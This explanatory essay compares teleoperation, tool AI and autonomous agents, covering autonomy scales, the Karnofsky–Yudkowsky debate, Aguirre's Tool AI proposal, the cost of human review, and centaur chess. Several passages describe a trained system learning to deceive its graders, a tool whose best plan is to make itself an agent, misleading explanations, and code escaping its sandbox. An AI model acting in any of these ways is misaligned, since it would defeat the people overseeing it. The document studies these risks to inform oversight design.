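# Human-Directed AI as an Alternative to Autonomous Agents: Teleoperation, Tool AI and Economic Pressure

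## What teleoperation, tool AI and agent AI are

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine's movements from a distance in real time. Nuclear laboratories have used it since the 1940s to handle material too dangerous to touch, and engineers later adapted it for use undersea, in space and in surgery. Some writers want developers to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar spirit, as a tool that gives people information and plans but leaves the acting to them. AI companies increasingly sell agents, which choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. The disagreement over which to build is partly about safety and partly about economics, because waiting for a person usually makes a system slower.

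### One task, done several ways

Suppose a chemist has to move a flask of radioactive liquid from a rack to a balance. The flask is in a hot cell, a shielded chamber for highly radioactive material, and the chemist works from outside. Akin, Howard and Oliveira (1983), in *Human Factors in Space Telepresence*, describe such laboratory work as precise handling of small objects in a confined area, often with a window and a direct mechanical link to the mechanical arm.

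That link is the master-slave manipulator (now often called leader-follower), a pair of linked arms in which the remote arm copies the operator's arm. Raymond Goertz's group at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois built the first in the late 1940s. When the chemist closes a hand, the tongs inside close on the neck of the flask. If the flask catches on the rack, the chemist feels the resistance in the handle and eases off. Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, defines teleoperation as extending a person's ability to sense and manipulate to a remote place. The manipulator is a pure case of this because the remote arm stays still until the chemist moves.

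With a computer between the two arms, the chemist can type an instruction to set flask four on the balance and keep clear of the open tray. The computer works out a path, drives the arm, and reports when the flask is down or when something blocks the way. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while the machine carries out the steps. In Sheridan's account, the person sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and the machine reports progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. One person can supervise many machines this way. The machine doesn't have to be far away, so the term applies to an office worker directing software as well as to an engineer directing an arm.

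A fully autonomous system would need even less human input. Someone asks for the weight of every sample by Friday, and the system works out that flask four has to move, when to move it, and what to do if the glass is cracked. The arm might be identical in all these cases. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) describes a continuum of human involvement, from direct control of every aspect of motion to nearly complete autonomy, all on the same or similar hardware.

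The supervised arm can work under either of two rules. Under the first, the computer displays the arm's path and waits for a keypress, so the flask stays in the rack if the chemist leaves. The chemist is a *human in the loop*, a person who must choose or approve an action before it happens. Under the second, the computer displays the path and starts moving the arm while the chemist keeps a finger near the stop button. If the chemist leaves, the arm still carries the flask to the balance. Here the chemist is a *human on the loop*, a person who watches the machine act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. Their causal test puts a person in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if it produces outputs by default but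 the person can prevent, modify or override them.

Baum and Laux point to an influential ten-level automation scale on which "acts if the human approves" sits one level below "allows the human a restricted time to veto". If the human does nothing, the system waits at the first of these levels but acts at the second. They also insist that an approval gate still counts as one however routine the sign-off becomes, and that occupying the right causal position does not make anyone an effective overseer. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch made a similar point about weapons in 2012, when it classed some systems with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. The phrase "human in the loop" also has looser senses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to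 autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material.

Tool AI and agent AI are terms for software that plans. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In his description, both kinds first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely intermediate effects of A and the other actions that scored well, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In the hot cell, a tool AI might calculate the weighing order that requires the least handling and display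 it beside the runners-up for the chemist, who would still operate the arm.

### Levels of autonomy

Many designs fall between a tool that only displays and an agent that only executes, and researchers sort them by level of autonomy, which is how much a machine decides and does without a person. The idea is older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation.

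The most useful scale for AI agents here is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, and is based on the user's role. They vary only that role and keep the model, its software tools and the request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an **operator** who plans the work, for instance deciding to read reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when the user clicks a button and completes lines of code. It executes actions only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion.

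At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**, and planning becomes shared. The agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites it, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. They work separately for stretches, but the user can still edit anything the agent produces and take over its work at any moment.

At level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and does most of the work, pausing to ask for the user's expertise or preferences. The user can stop the agent, comment and ask for changes, but may no longer be able to take over.

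At level 4 the user is an **approver** and no longer has a say in the plan, which the agent shows only for information. The agent turns to the user when it needs a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that requires approval. For example, Feng and colleagues write that a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants in the format of the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. They name rubber-stamping as an open problem at this level.

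At level 5 the user is an **observer** who has an activity log and can influence the work only by using an emergency off-switch.

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it, which is nearly the opposite of the user being the consultant.

Real products rarely stay at one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places 30 agents on the user-role scale, based on public documents and the products as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had started them. A single chat product could answer a question at level 1 and then carry out a long research task at level 3 or above. The sample leans towards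 autonomy because a product had to reach level 2 to enter the index, but it shows that "tool" and "agent" can be two modes of the same software.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can set it separately from capability. For example, developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple agent with only a calculator run all day unattended. This is clearly right about what developers can do, but it fits less well with the proposed test of an agent's autonomy level. The test measures the least user involvement with which the agent still passes a set of tasks, so a more capable agent will tend to earn a higher level whatever its designers intended. It is also harder to say whether capability and autonomy will stay separate in practice once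 customers prefer agents that need less help.

### Who supplies the judgement

Teleoperation is below the lowest level of the user-role scale, because even a level 1 agent carries out small tasks by itself. This makes it a plausible model for human-directed AI, though it fits in one respect and not in another.

| Arrangement | Who works out what to do | Who does it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
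| Teleoperation | The person | The machine, following the person's movements | Nothing moves |
| Tool AI | Largely the machine | The person | The plan stays on the screen |
| Agent with approval prompts (requests for permission to take one particular action) | The machine | The machine, after consent | The action waits |
| Agent with a human on the loop | The machine | The machine | The action goes ahead |

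A chemist using a hot cell knows what a secure grip looks like and works through a machine only because of the radiation. "A teleoperator system is not a robot," wrote Martin and Hamel (1984) in *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments*. They put the person in the control loop as the decision maker, and saw the benefit in combining human reasoning with a machine's strength and resistance to hostile surroundings. But working this way is clumsy and slow. By their figures, a job that takes an hour by hand takes about eight hours with two arms that relay force to the operator, and about 500 with an arm that relays none and is controlled by switches. People accepted this because they had no alternative. As late as 1995, the National Research Council wrote that there was often no substitute for human planning and sensorimotor skill, especially in unstructured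 places.

With tool AI, the machine supplies much of the judgement and the person consents to its suggestions. In Karnofsky's example, Google Maps is "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". Consent to a route is still meaningful, because checking a plan is often easier than devising one. The driver may know about a street market that the map lacks, can compare the alternatives at a glance, and will find out within the hour if the advice was bad.

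Checking a plan gets harder as plans grow longer and as the planner's skill exceeds the checker's. If the program in the hot cell recommended an order for mixing the contents of forty flasks, for reasons a specialist would need a week to follow, the chemist could refuse but would have little basis for doing so. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a competent approver of an AI agent's actions has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, follow a plan of many steps, and keep the agent's goals and earlier actions in mind. They conclude that current interfaces do not support this work. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, but it draws on decades of research into automation.

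Besides asking whether a person is in or on the loop, Baum and Laux ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. A radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history, with software flagging likely abnormalities, still forms an independent judgement. A surgeon who sees the patient's inner structures through a computer-generated overlay judges through the machine, because the judgement could not have the same content without it. An approver who knows a plan only from the planner's own summary is closer to the surgeon. The approval step still blocks the action until someone approves it, but it is a weaker independent check.

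Sheridan notes that operators who steer remote arms by video easily lose track of where the arms are and how fast they are moving. These mistakes tend to show at once, as when a flask tips over, whereas a bad plan can look sound for a long time. Success at steering a clumsy arm is therefore weak evidence about whether people can check a machine that plans better than they do. We can learn from the history of hot cells how long people will put up with slow, costly direct control when machines lack judgement, but not what they will do when machines have it.

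### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of human-directed AI argue that developers should keep powerful systems as tools, because people can get most of the benefit from good answers and plans without letting a machine act on its own mistakes or aims. Opponents such as the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argue that tools will lose out to agents, which get more done and learn from doing it. A third group would let agents act without steering each step, while people set the goals, watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong.

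Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether high capability requires agency. If a system can become an outstanding scientist or engineer only by trying things and seeing what happens, a pure tool will be less capable as well as less convenient. If it can reach the same level while only answering questions, the remaining advantages of agents are speed and cost. Another disputed question is whether human approval prevents harm. The arguments for tools and for supervision both depend on people catching bad plans, so both are much weaker if people mostly approve whatever they are shown.

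Competition matters even if human approval works. A firm that requires a person to approve an AI's actions has to pay that person and wait for their decisions, so a rival that drops the requirement may undersell it. The strength of this pressure probably depends on the industry, the cost of an error and who pays for it. Where the pressure is strong, human direction would survive only if laws, contracts or agreements between developers could preserve it. People disagree about whether any such rule could be enforced against a competitor who gains by breaking it.

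## The case for keeping AI a tool that people direct

### Minsky's remote-controlled economy

In *Telepresence*, published in the magazine *Omni* in June 1980, Marvin Minsky proposed that people do much of the world's dangerous work through machines. Minsky, who had founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. Mechanical hands in another room or city, or on another planet, would copy the wearer's movements, and the wearer would see and feel what the hands touched. He had set out an earlier version in an MIT memo, *Toward a Remotely-Manned Energy and Production Economy* (1979).

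Minsky thought the remote arms then in use at nuclear sites were little better than pliers. He preferred the word "telepresence" to "teleoperator" because it stressed sensory feedback. He wanted that feedback to be so good that operators would hardly notice they weren't using their own hands. He estimated this might take 10 to 20 years and cost $1 billion, less than the price of one nuclear reactor.

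Minsky expected safety to be the most immediate benefit of telepresence. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a technician inside the damaged building could absorb a year's permitted radiation dose in minutes. Minsky put the cost of repairs and lost energy at $1 billion and thought telepresence might have cut it to a few million. If a remotely operated mine collapsed, robots would be destroyed but no miners would die. Surgeons could use tiny remote-controlled hands to repair blood vessels in the brain, and people on Earth could build factories on the Moon. He also expected a freer labour market, in which someone in Botswana or India could sell skills in Japan or Antarctica and depend less on any one employer.

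The plan is attractive because the machine adds strength, reach and protection while the worker keeps the job and the judgement. But Minsky expected many operators to hand their tasks over to robots and become "supervisors". He also called it inevitable that, as artificial intelligence improved, computers would control the same sensors and hands. In 1980 people had to supply the skill because computers couldn't do many things that any child can. The case for having people direct machines more skilled than themselves must rest on a different reason.

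### Karnofsky's argument for tools

Holden Karnofsky made a case for keeping AI a tool in his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). This research group thought a very powerful AI would be dangerous unless its designers gave it the right goals. He thought the group had simply assumed that such an AI would be an agent. His passage on this point also circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

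Holden Karnofsky's argument starts from the example of Google Maps. No single quantity drives the whole program, although its choice of routes, like any behaviour, could be described as maximising something. Nothing in the program would therefore lead it to trick the driver into taking a bad route.

Karnofsky then extended the argument to any program that calculates the best action and then either displays or executes it. If the calculation is a separate step in the code, programmers can choose which of the two comes next. He believed nearly all existing software allowed this choice. IBM's Watson, for instance, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any.

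His claim about honesty depends on this structure. The tool is told to find the action that scores highest and to summarise the calculation, and neither instruction tells it to raise the score in the real world. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to slant its summary to manipulate the reader. He contrasted such a tool with the "oracle" that the institute discussed, an agent with goals of its own whose makers confine it to answering questions. If he was right, people could examine a tool's reasoning without fear of deception, and could use the tool to test a set of goals before giving them to an agent.

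Some critics expected powerful AI to come from an agent that rewrites its own code. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others worried that a system would have to act in order to gather data. In his design, the tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, explains what to collect and why. People could stop reviewing a step once experience had shown that it worked as intended. This is sensible but awkward for his case, because a tool becomes an agent once enough of its steps go unreviewed.

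He had also heard the argument that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it does not remove the competitive pressure to build agents.

### What became of the argument

Separating calculation from action has a weakness that Karnofsky knew about before he published. In an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he discussed a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn pointed out that someone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the query is which packets to send over the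 internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be "enormously dangerous", though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. Programmers who can replace "execute" with "display" can also change it back. Gwern and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised wider objections. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* called the idea a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

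A larger difficulty is that developers no longer write the calculation by hand. In the emails, Karnofsky found it hard to imagine trial and error producing a general AI, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He expected people to work out the right algorithm and run it on fast hardware. Today's systems instead learn from data or experience. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, so programmers don't write separate instructions for scoring actions and for reporting them.

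By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. This method trains a system by letting it try actions and adjusting it towards those that score well. Modern training also seemed to make a system's reasoning extremely hard to inspect. He had guessed that AI researchers were unworried because they had something like his distinction between tools and agents in mind, but he found none of them using it. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought there was a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

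*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a December 2022 post on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, includes a related idea, "limited AI", among its three hopes. Developers might, for example, train a system to write the code that a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal, which leaves less room for unpredictable behaviour. Karnofsky guessed that the goal-driven version would get more done in a competitive world, but that limited systems might still be good enough to help researchers make stronger ones safe. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the common view that developers all wish they could slow down, saying that many of them want to race.

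The 2022 post also gives a reason to doubt that a tool would be honest. If the people grading a system are mistaken about a question, they will reward it for the wrong answer, and so may unintentionally train it to deceive, even if it has only ever answered questions. Part of Karnofsky's argument still holds, because people can deny a trained system any means of acting and can refuse its plans. But they can no longer infer from its design that its summaries are honest. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, is an attempt to restore that assurance through a different kind of training.

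### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, defines tools by their properties rather than by separate steps in the code. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) breaks artificial general intelligence (AGI) into autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people, since these could replace people outright and might escape their control. He wants governments to prevent such systems, partly through liability and limits on computing, and developers to build Tool AI instead.

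In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre describes which systems would count as tools, based on their autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or capability, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. Aguirre considers these the least problematic. A system with two of these properties, such as a highly intelligent general one that only answers questions, would be more useful but need much more careful management. He doesn't claim that tools are always safe, but compares the difference between tools and autonomous AI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

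Aguirre's category of tools is wider than Karnofsky's. It includes the bidding bot, which acts without asking anyone, because people can control it. He wants people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the key decisions. When a system acts alone, he thinks its makers should state how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. He calls this a very ambitious programme. In 2025 he thought such proofs were feasible for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to make them feasible for more complex ones.

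Aguirre claims that people can get almost everything they want from AI without combining the three properties. Many of the most capable systems are already narrow, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. Giving biologists and chemists better tools can speed up medicine without replacing them. Developers could also join several limited components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, while people monitor how the parts work together. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But humanity could still build AGI later, once it knew how to do so safely, whereas it might never recover from building it too early.

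That is a good argument for waiting if the delay doesn't do too much harm, though it offers little to someone with a fatal illness now. The claim that people would lose little is harder to assess, because Aguirre supports it with examples and doesn't estimate how much more autonomous systems could do than tools. The examples are most convincing in fields with plenty of experts to use the tools. Where experts' time limits progress, a tool that needs their direction will deliver less of the benefit.

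Other supporters often see tools as a temporary measure. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, wrote a Tool AI scenario with 13 named contributors, including Aguirre. Nearly every expert it interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term. A member of the project later said that people mostly saw it as an interim solution that kept the option of AGI open. People who prefer tools also do not necessarily want to ban agents. One commenter on the scenario had run a survey on the same online forum, and only one of 39 votes was for banning AI agents, although the question implied a permanent ban.

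Aguirre returned to the subject in a 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode about it, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, which covers races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. He argues that these races can concentrate power and undermine human agency, and again recommends purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. Including attention and attachment broadens the case considerably, because a chatbot can compete for both through conversation alone.

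### Risk and ceded control

Aguirre worries most about the threshold where the three properties meet. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk increases with every step towards autonomy. The paper, by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distinguishes five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's operation the model controls.

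| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
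| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the model writes and runs | Nothing |

Feng and colleagues' scale measures the user's role, while this one measures what the code lets the model do. An agent could therefore be near the top of this scale even if its user had to approve every action.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how risk changes between levels of autonomy. They reviewed product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and earlier research, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some problems, such as language models producing false statements, come from the underlying model and exist at every level, but autonomy can make their consequences worse. An error can lead a model with access to tools to choose the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent it can cause further errors. An agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could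 also drain the account. Actions that seem safe individually may combine to cause harm.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts that benefits such as efficiency can grow with autonomy. It opposes only the highest of five levels of autonomy, at which a system can write and run new code. Such a system can create security breaches that its developers never foresaw. At the other four levels, developers control what code the system can use, so they can, for instance, block communication with outsiders.

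People who cede more control probably expose themselves to more kinds of harm. How much harm they should expect overall also depends on how often the machine and the person make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent. If a machine does a task more reliably than its supervisor, giving the supervisor more control could increase the risk. Their paper classifies possible harms but doesn't count actual ones at each level, so it can't show which effect is larger.

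Drawing the line at new code is also difficult, because coding agents routinely write and run programs, often inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks the code can reach. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which seems to exempt an agent in a secure sandbox. Their argument is strongest against systems whose access isn't reliably limited.

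One historical warning is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The computers acted as tools, displaying a warning and leaving the response to people, so the episode is good evidence for requiring a human decision before a launch. But the people involved could consult other instruments, whereas someone approving an AI's plan may have only the AI's own account of it.

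### Which risks a human decision removes

Keeping an AI system as a tool helps most with preventing unwanted actions and stopping the system from acting faster than people can oversee. A bad plan does nothing until someone carries it out, so a person who spots the flaw can decline. An agent working overnight might take thousands of steps based on a mistaken assumption, whereas a tool's mistaken plan would still be unexecuted in the morning. These protections hold even if nobody understands how the system works internally, as long as it has no hidden way to act. Tallinn added that the calculation itself must have no harmful side effects, such as taking over more computers to find an answer.

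Requiring a human decision doesn't prevent misuse, because the person deciding is the one who intends the harm. Aguirre points out that someone who wants a chemical weapon today needs money and a team of chemists willing to help. A capable and obedient AI could remove that obstacle. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough if companies manage access responsibly. He would also restrict what developers release to the public, because users can usually strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. These restrictions may well work, but the protection comes from them rather than from human direction, and autonomous agents would need them too.

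Persuasive bad advice can also mislead the person making the decision. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually correct. Aguirre also worries about deliberate manipulation, and expects companies to use AI to capture attention and influence what people buy. He admits that society's failure to control this so far is a bad sign. His remedies include rules on privacy and manipulation, and AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests above their provider's. Such a duty would discourage companies from misleading customers, but would do less to prevent unintentional errors or a tendency, acquired in training, to tell people what they want to hear.

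Many people could still lose their jobs even if AI remains a tool. Aguirre thinks AI would replace fewer workers outright without AGI, but still expects huge displacement over a period of years. He supports some form of universal basic income or assets, and more reward for work that is hard to automate. Minsky's operators would have kept their jobs because the machines couldn't do the work without them, but a tool that supplies most of the judgement might let one person do the work of several.

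Power could also become more concentrated even if a person made every decision. A government or company with exclusive use of an outstanding AI adviser might gain an enormous advantage. Aguirre's main answer is to prevent AGI, which could replace whole groups of people and so free its owner from needing them. Tools have an advantage here because their owner still needs staff to carry out plans, and staff can refuse to cooperate or leak the plans. He also suggests spreading the remaining power through publicly owned AI developers, payments to people whose data trained the models, and state funds that hold shares in AI companies. He thinks the risks of Tool AI are probably manageable as long as it stays about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but newer models have already passed that level.

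## The case that tools will give way to agents

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012. He allowed that a planner which only displays its plans might be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious or easy one. Someone would still have to turn the simple-sounding English instruction "just make suggestions" into a program, and he thought a tool and an agent would share most of the difficult parts.

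Yudkowsky started from Karnofsky's sketch of a planner that scores every possible action and reports the best one. No real program can try every action. Even a route finder takes shortcuts, and on harder problems the answer depends on the shortcuts as well as the goal, so a planner with the right goal may still produce a strange plan. Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, but researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could outdo them would have to do original research and write its own code, so it would be very different from Google Maps.

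The sketch also assumes that the program understands what the user wants, predicts the world accurately and can explain its choice. Tools were supposed to be safe in large part because they could explain their choices, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could use those explanations to check the most valuable plans. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

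Asking a program for understandable plans still leaves a problem, because the program then needs a way to score its explanations. If it scores them by how accurate the user's beliefs turn out to be, a gloomy forecast can score well because it discourages the user and so comes true. If it scores them by how good the outcome is, a false explanation can score highest when acting on it leads to a good result.

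A tool's plans are hardest to check when nobody can try them out first. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and test it on cells before any patient takes it. Gwern, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that people can check some answers easily and can verify a random sample of others with more effort. They could do much less to test or check a plan to reorganise a national power grid, so the user would have to take much of it on trust.

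### When the best plan is to let the AI act

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that when a tool searches for the best plan to achieve almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan can use whatever resources the owner has, such as money, energy and influence, and the AI itself is an unusually effective one. This conclusion follows from how the tool scores plans and doesn't require the tool to want freedom.

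Such a plan might be hard to recognise. It could be a complicated project that happens to copy the AI's software into an agent, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. One reader objected that people could tell a tool to do a limited task and stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. He also called his example a toy and said the main question was how far it applied to the real world.

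People can refuse a plan of this kind if they recognise it, but they may not want to, since letting the AI handle a task will often make sense, at least for its owner. Owners can also think of this without the AI suggesting it, so the argument is partly about economics.

### The price of waiting for a person

Karnofsky expected AI to develop as a tool because he thought most software made suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most software does not. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Designers leave people out when consulting them isn't worth the effort.

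Gwern develops this into the economic half of his case, arguing that customers mostly want results and that advice is a substitute for them. A driver who asks for a route, for example, would rather be driven there. He also cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning to consider the later effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

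The cost of keeping a person involved follows from Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a whole job gains when only part of it becomes faster. If a fraction *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of human review. If an AI does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 1.09 hours, about a ninth of the original time. Further improvements to the AI will hardly help, because the hour of review caps the speedup at tenfold. A rival that uses the same AI without review finishes in 0.09 hours, about twelve times faster than with review.

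| Speed-up of the nine hours | Time with review | Time without review | How much sooner the rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 hours | 54 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours | 5.4 minutes | 12 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.01 hours | 32 seconds | 112 times |

The reviewer still takes an hour, but that hour grows from a tenth of the job to more than nine-tenths of it. Removing a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most about 11%, slightly more than the 10% limit Gwern gives. He is right that if a person accounts for half the delay in each stock trade, better software can at most double the speed of trading. He thinks this explains why the trading firm Knight Capital had too few people in the loop to stop a faulty program before the losses mounted.

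Amdahl's law is about how long one job takes. A firm with about a dozen reviewers working in parallel could finish as many jobs a day as the rival in the example, although each customer would still wait an hour and the firm would have to pay a dozen salaries. The wait would ruin a stock trader but would hardly matter to a bridge designer. Review can also save time overall. If it catches a serious mistake in one job out of 50, and each mistake would take 100 hours to fix, an hour of review saves two hours of fixing on average. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and he expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

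He also doubts that reviewers will keep catching mistakes. As people rely on a machine, they lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who always follow satellite navigation, and eventually they may introduce more errors than they remove. He suggests this may already be true of airline pilots, and he thinks operational pressure leads the people who oversee military drones to rubber-stamp decisions. His most detailed example is chess.

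### How human-computer chess teams fared

In Gwern's account, chess grandmasters who played with a computer's help at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the program and chose between its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then, people mainly prepared the opening moves.

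The tournament record shows the same trend over a longer period. Some of the world's top chess players competed with computer help at León in Spain between 1998 and 2002. Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed from 2005 to 2008, open to people, programs and mixed teams known as centaurs. Two amateurs with three computers won the first by beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Shoresh and Loewenstein point out in *Modeling the Centaur* (2025) that centaurs consistently won these events, even though the programs could already beat any human.

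Whether centaurs played better moves than computers alone depended on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later chess program to grade the moves of both. Centaurs had 42 of the 50 best performances by how often their moves matched the program's choice, but slightly under half of the best by average size of error.

People were still improving on the play of chess programs in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a tournament Nickel directed with 30 players, who could play as centaurs or leave a program to play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led the unaided programs by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. They had white, and so moved first, in 20 of those wins, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in the opening. This agrees with Gwern about what people contributed,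 but centaurs were still ahead seven years after the date he gives for the turning point. Nickel also listed operating errors and lost time among the centaurs' weaknesses.

The useful human skills had also changed. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and computer-only tournaments. Once programs were involved, chess skill no longer explained who won, but skill at choosing, tuning and working with the programs made a lasting difference. That skill was unrelated or even negatively related to how well someone played chess.

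Correspondence chess best shows what happened next. Its players can legally use any program and have days to think about a move, so delay hardly matters and the results depend on whether human judgement still adds anything. According to the American correspondence league CCLA, draws rose from 75% of games in the 25th world championship final to 93% in the 30th. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two wins, one of them thanks to an opponent's clerical error. Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by researching positions until he found a move whose value lay too far ahead for the programs to see. Programs based on neural networks have left very few such moves to find.

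The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games were draws and that all ten wins resulted from the death of a former champion during the event. Ten players shared the title. The next final began with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to play.

Gwern was therefore right about where chess was heading. But the finals don't show that people make the programs play worse, because no unaided program took part. Two strong sides will probably draw whether or not a person helps them. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, whereas in most work someone has to decide what counts as a good result. A person may keep contributing to that decision after the machine has become better at everything else.

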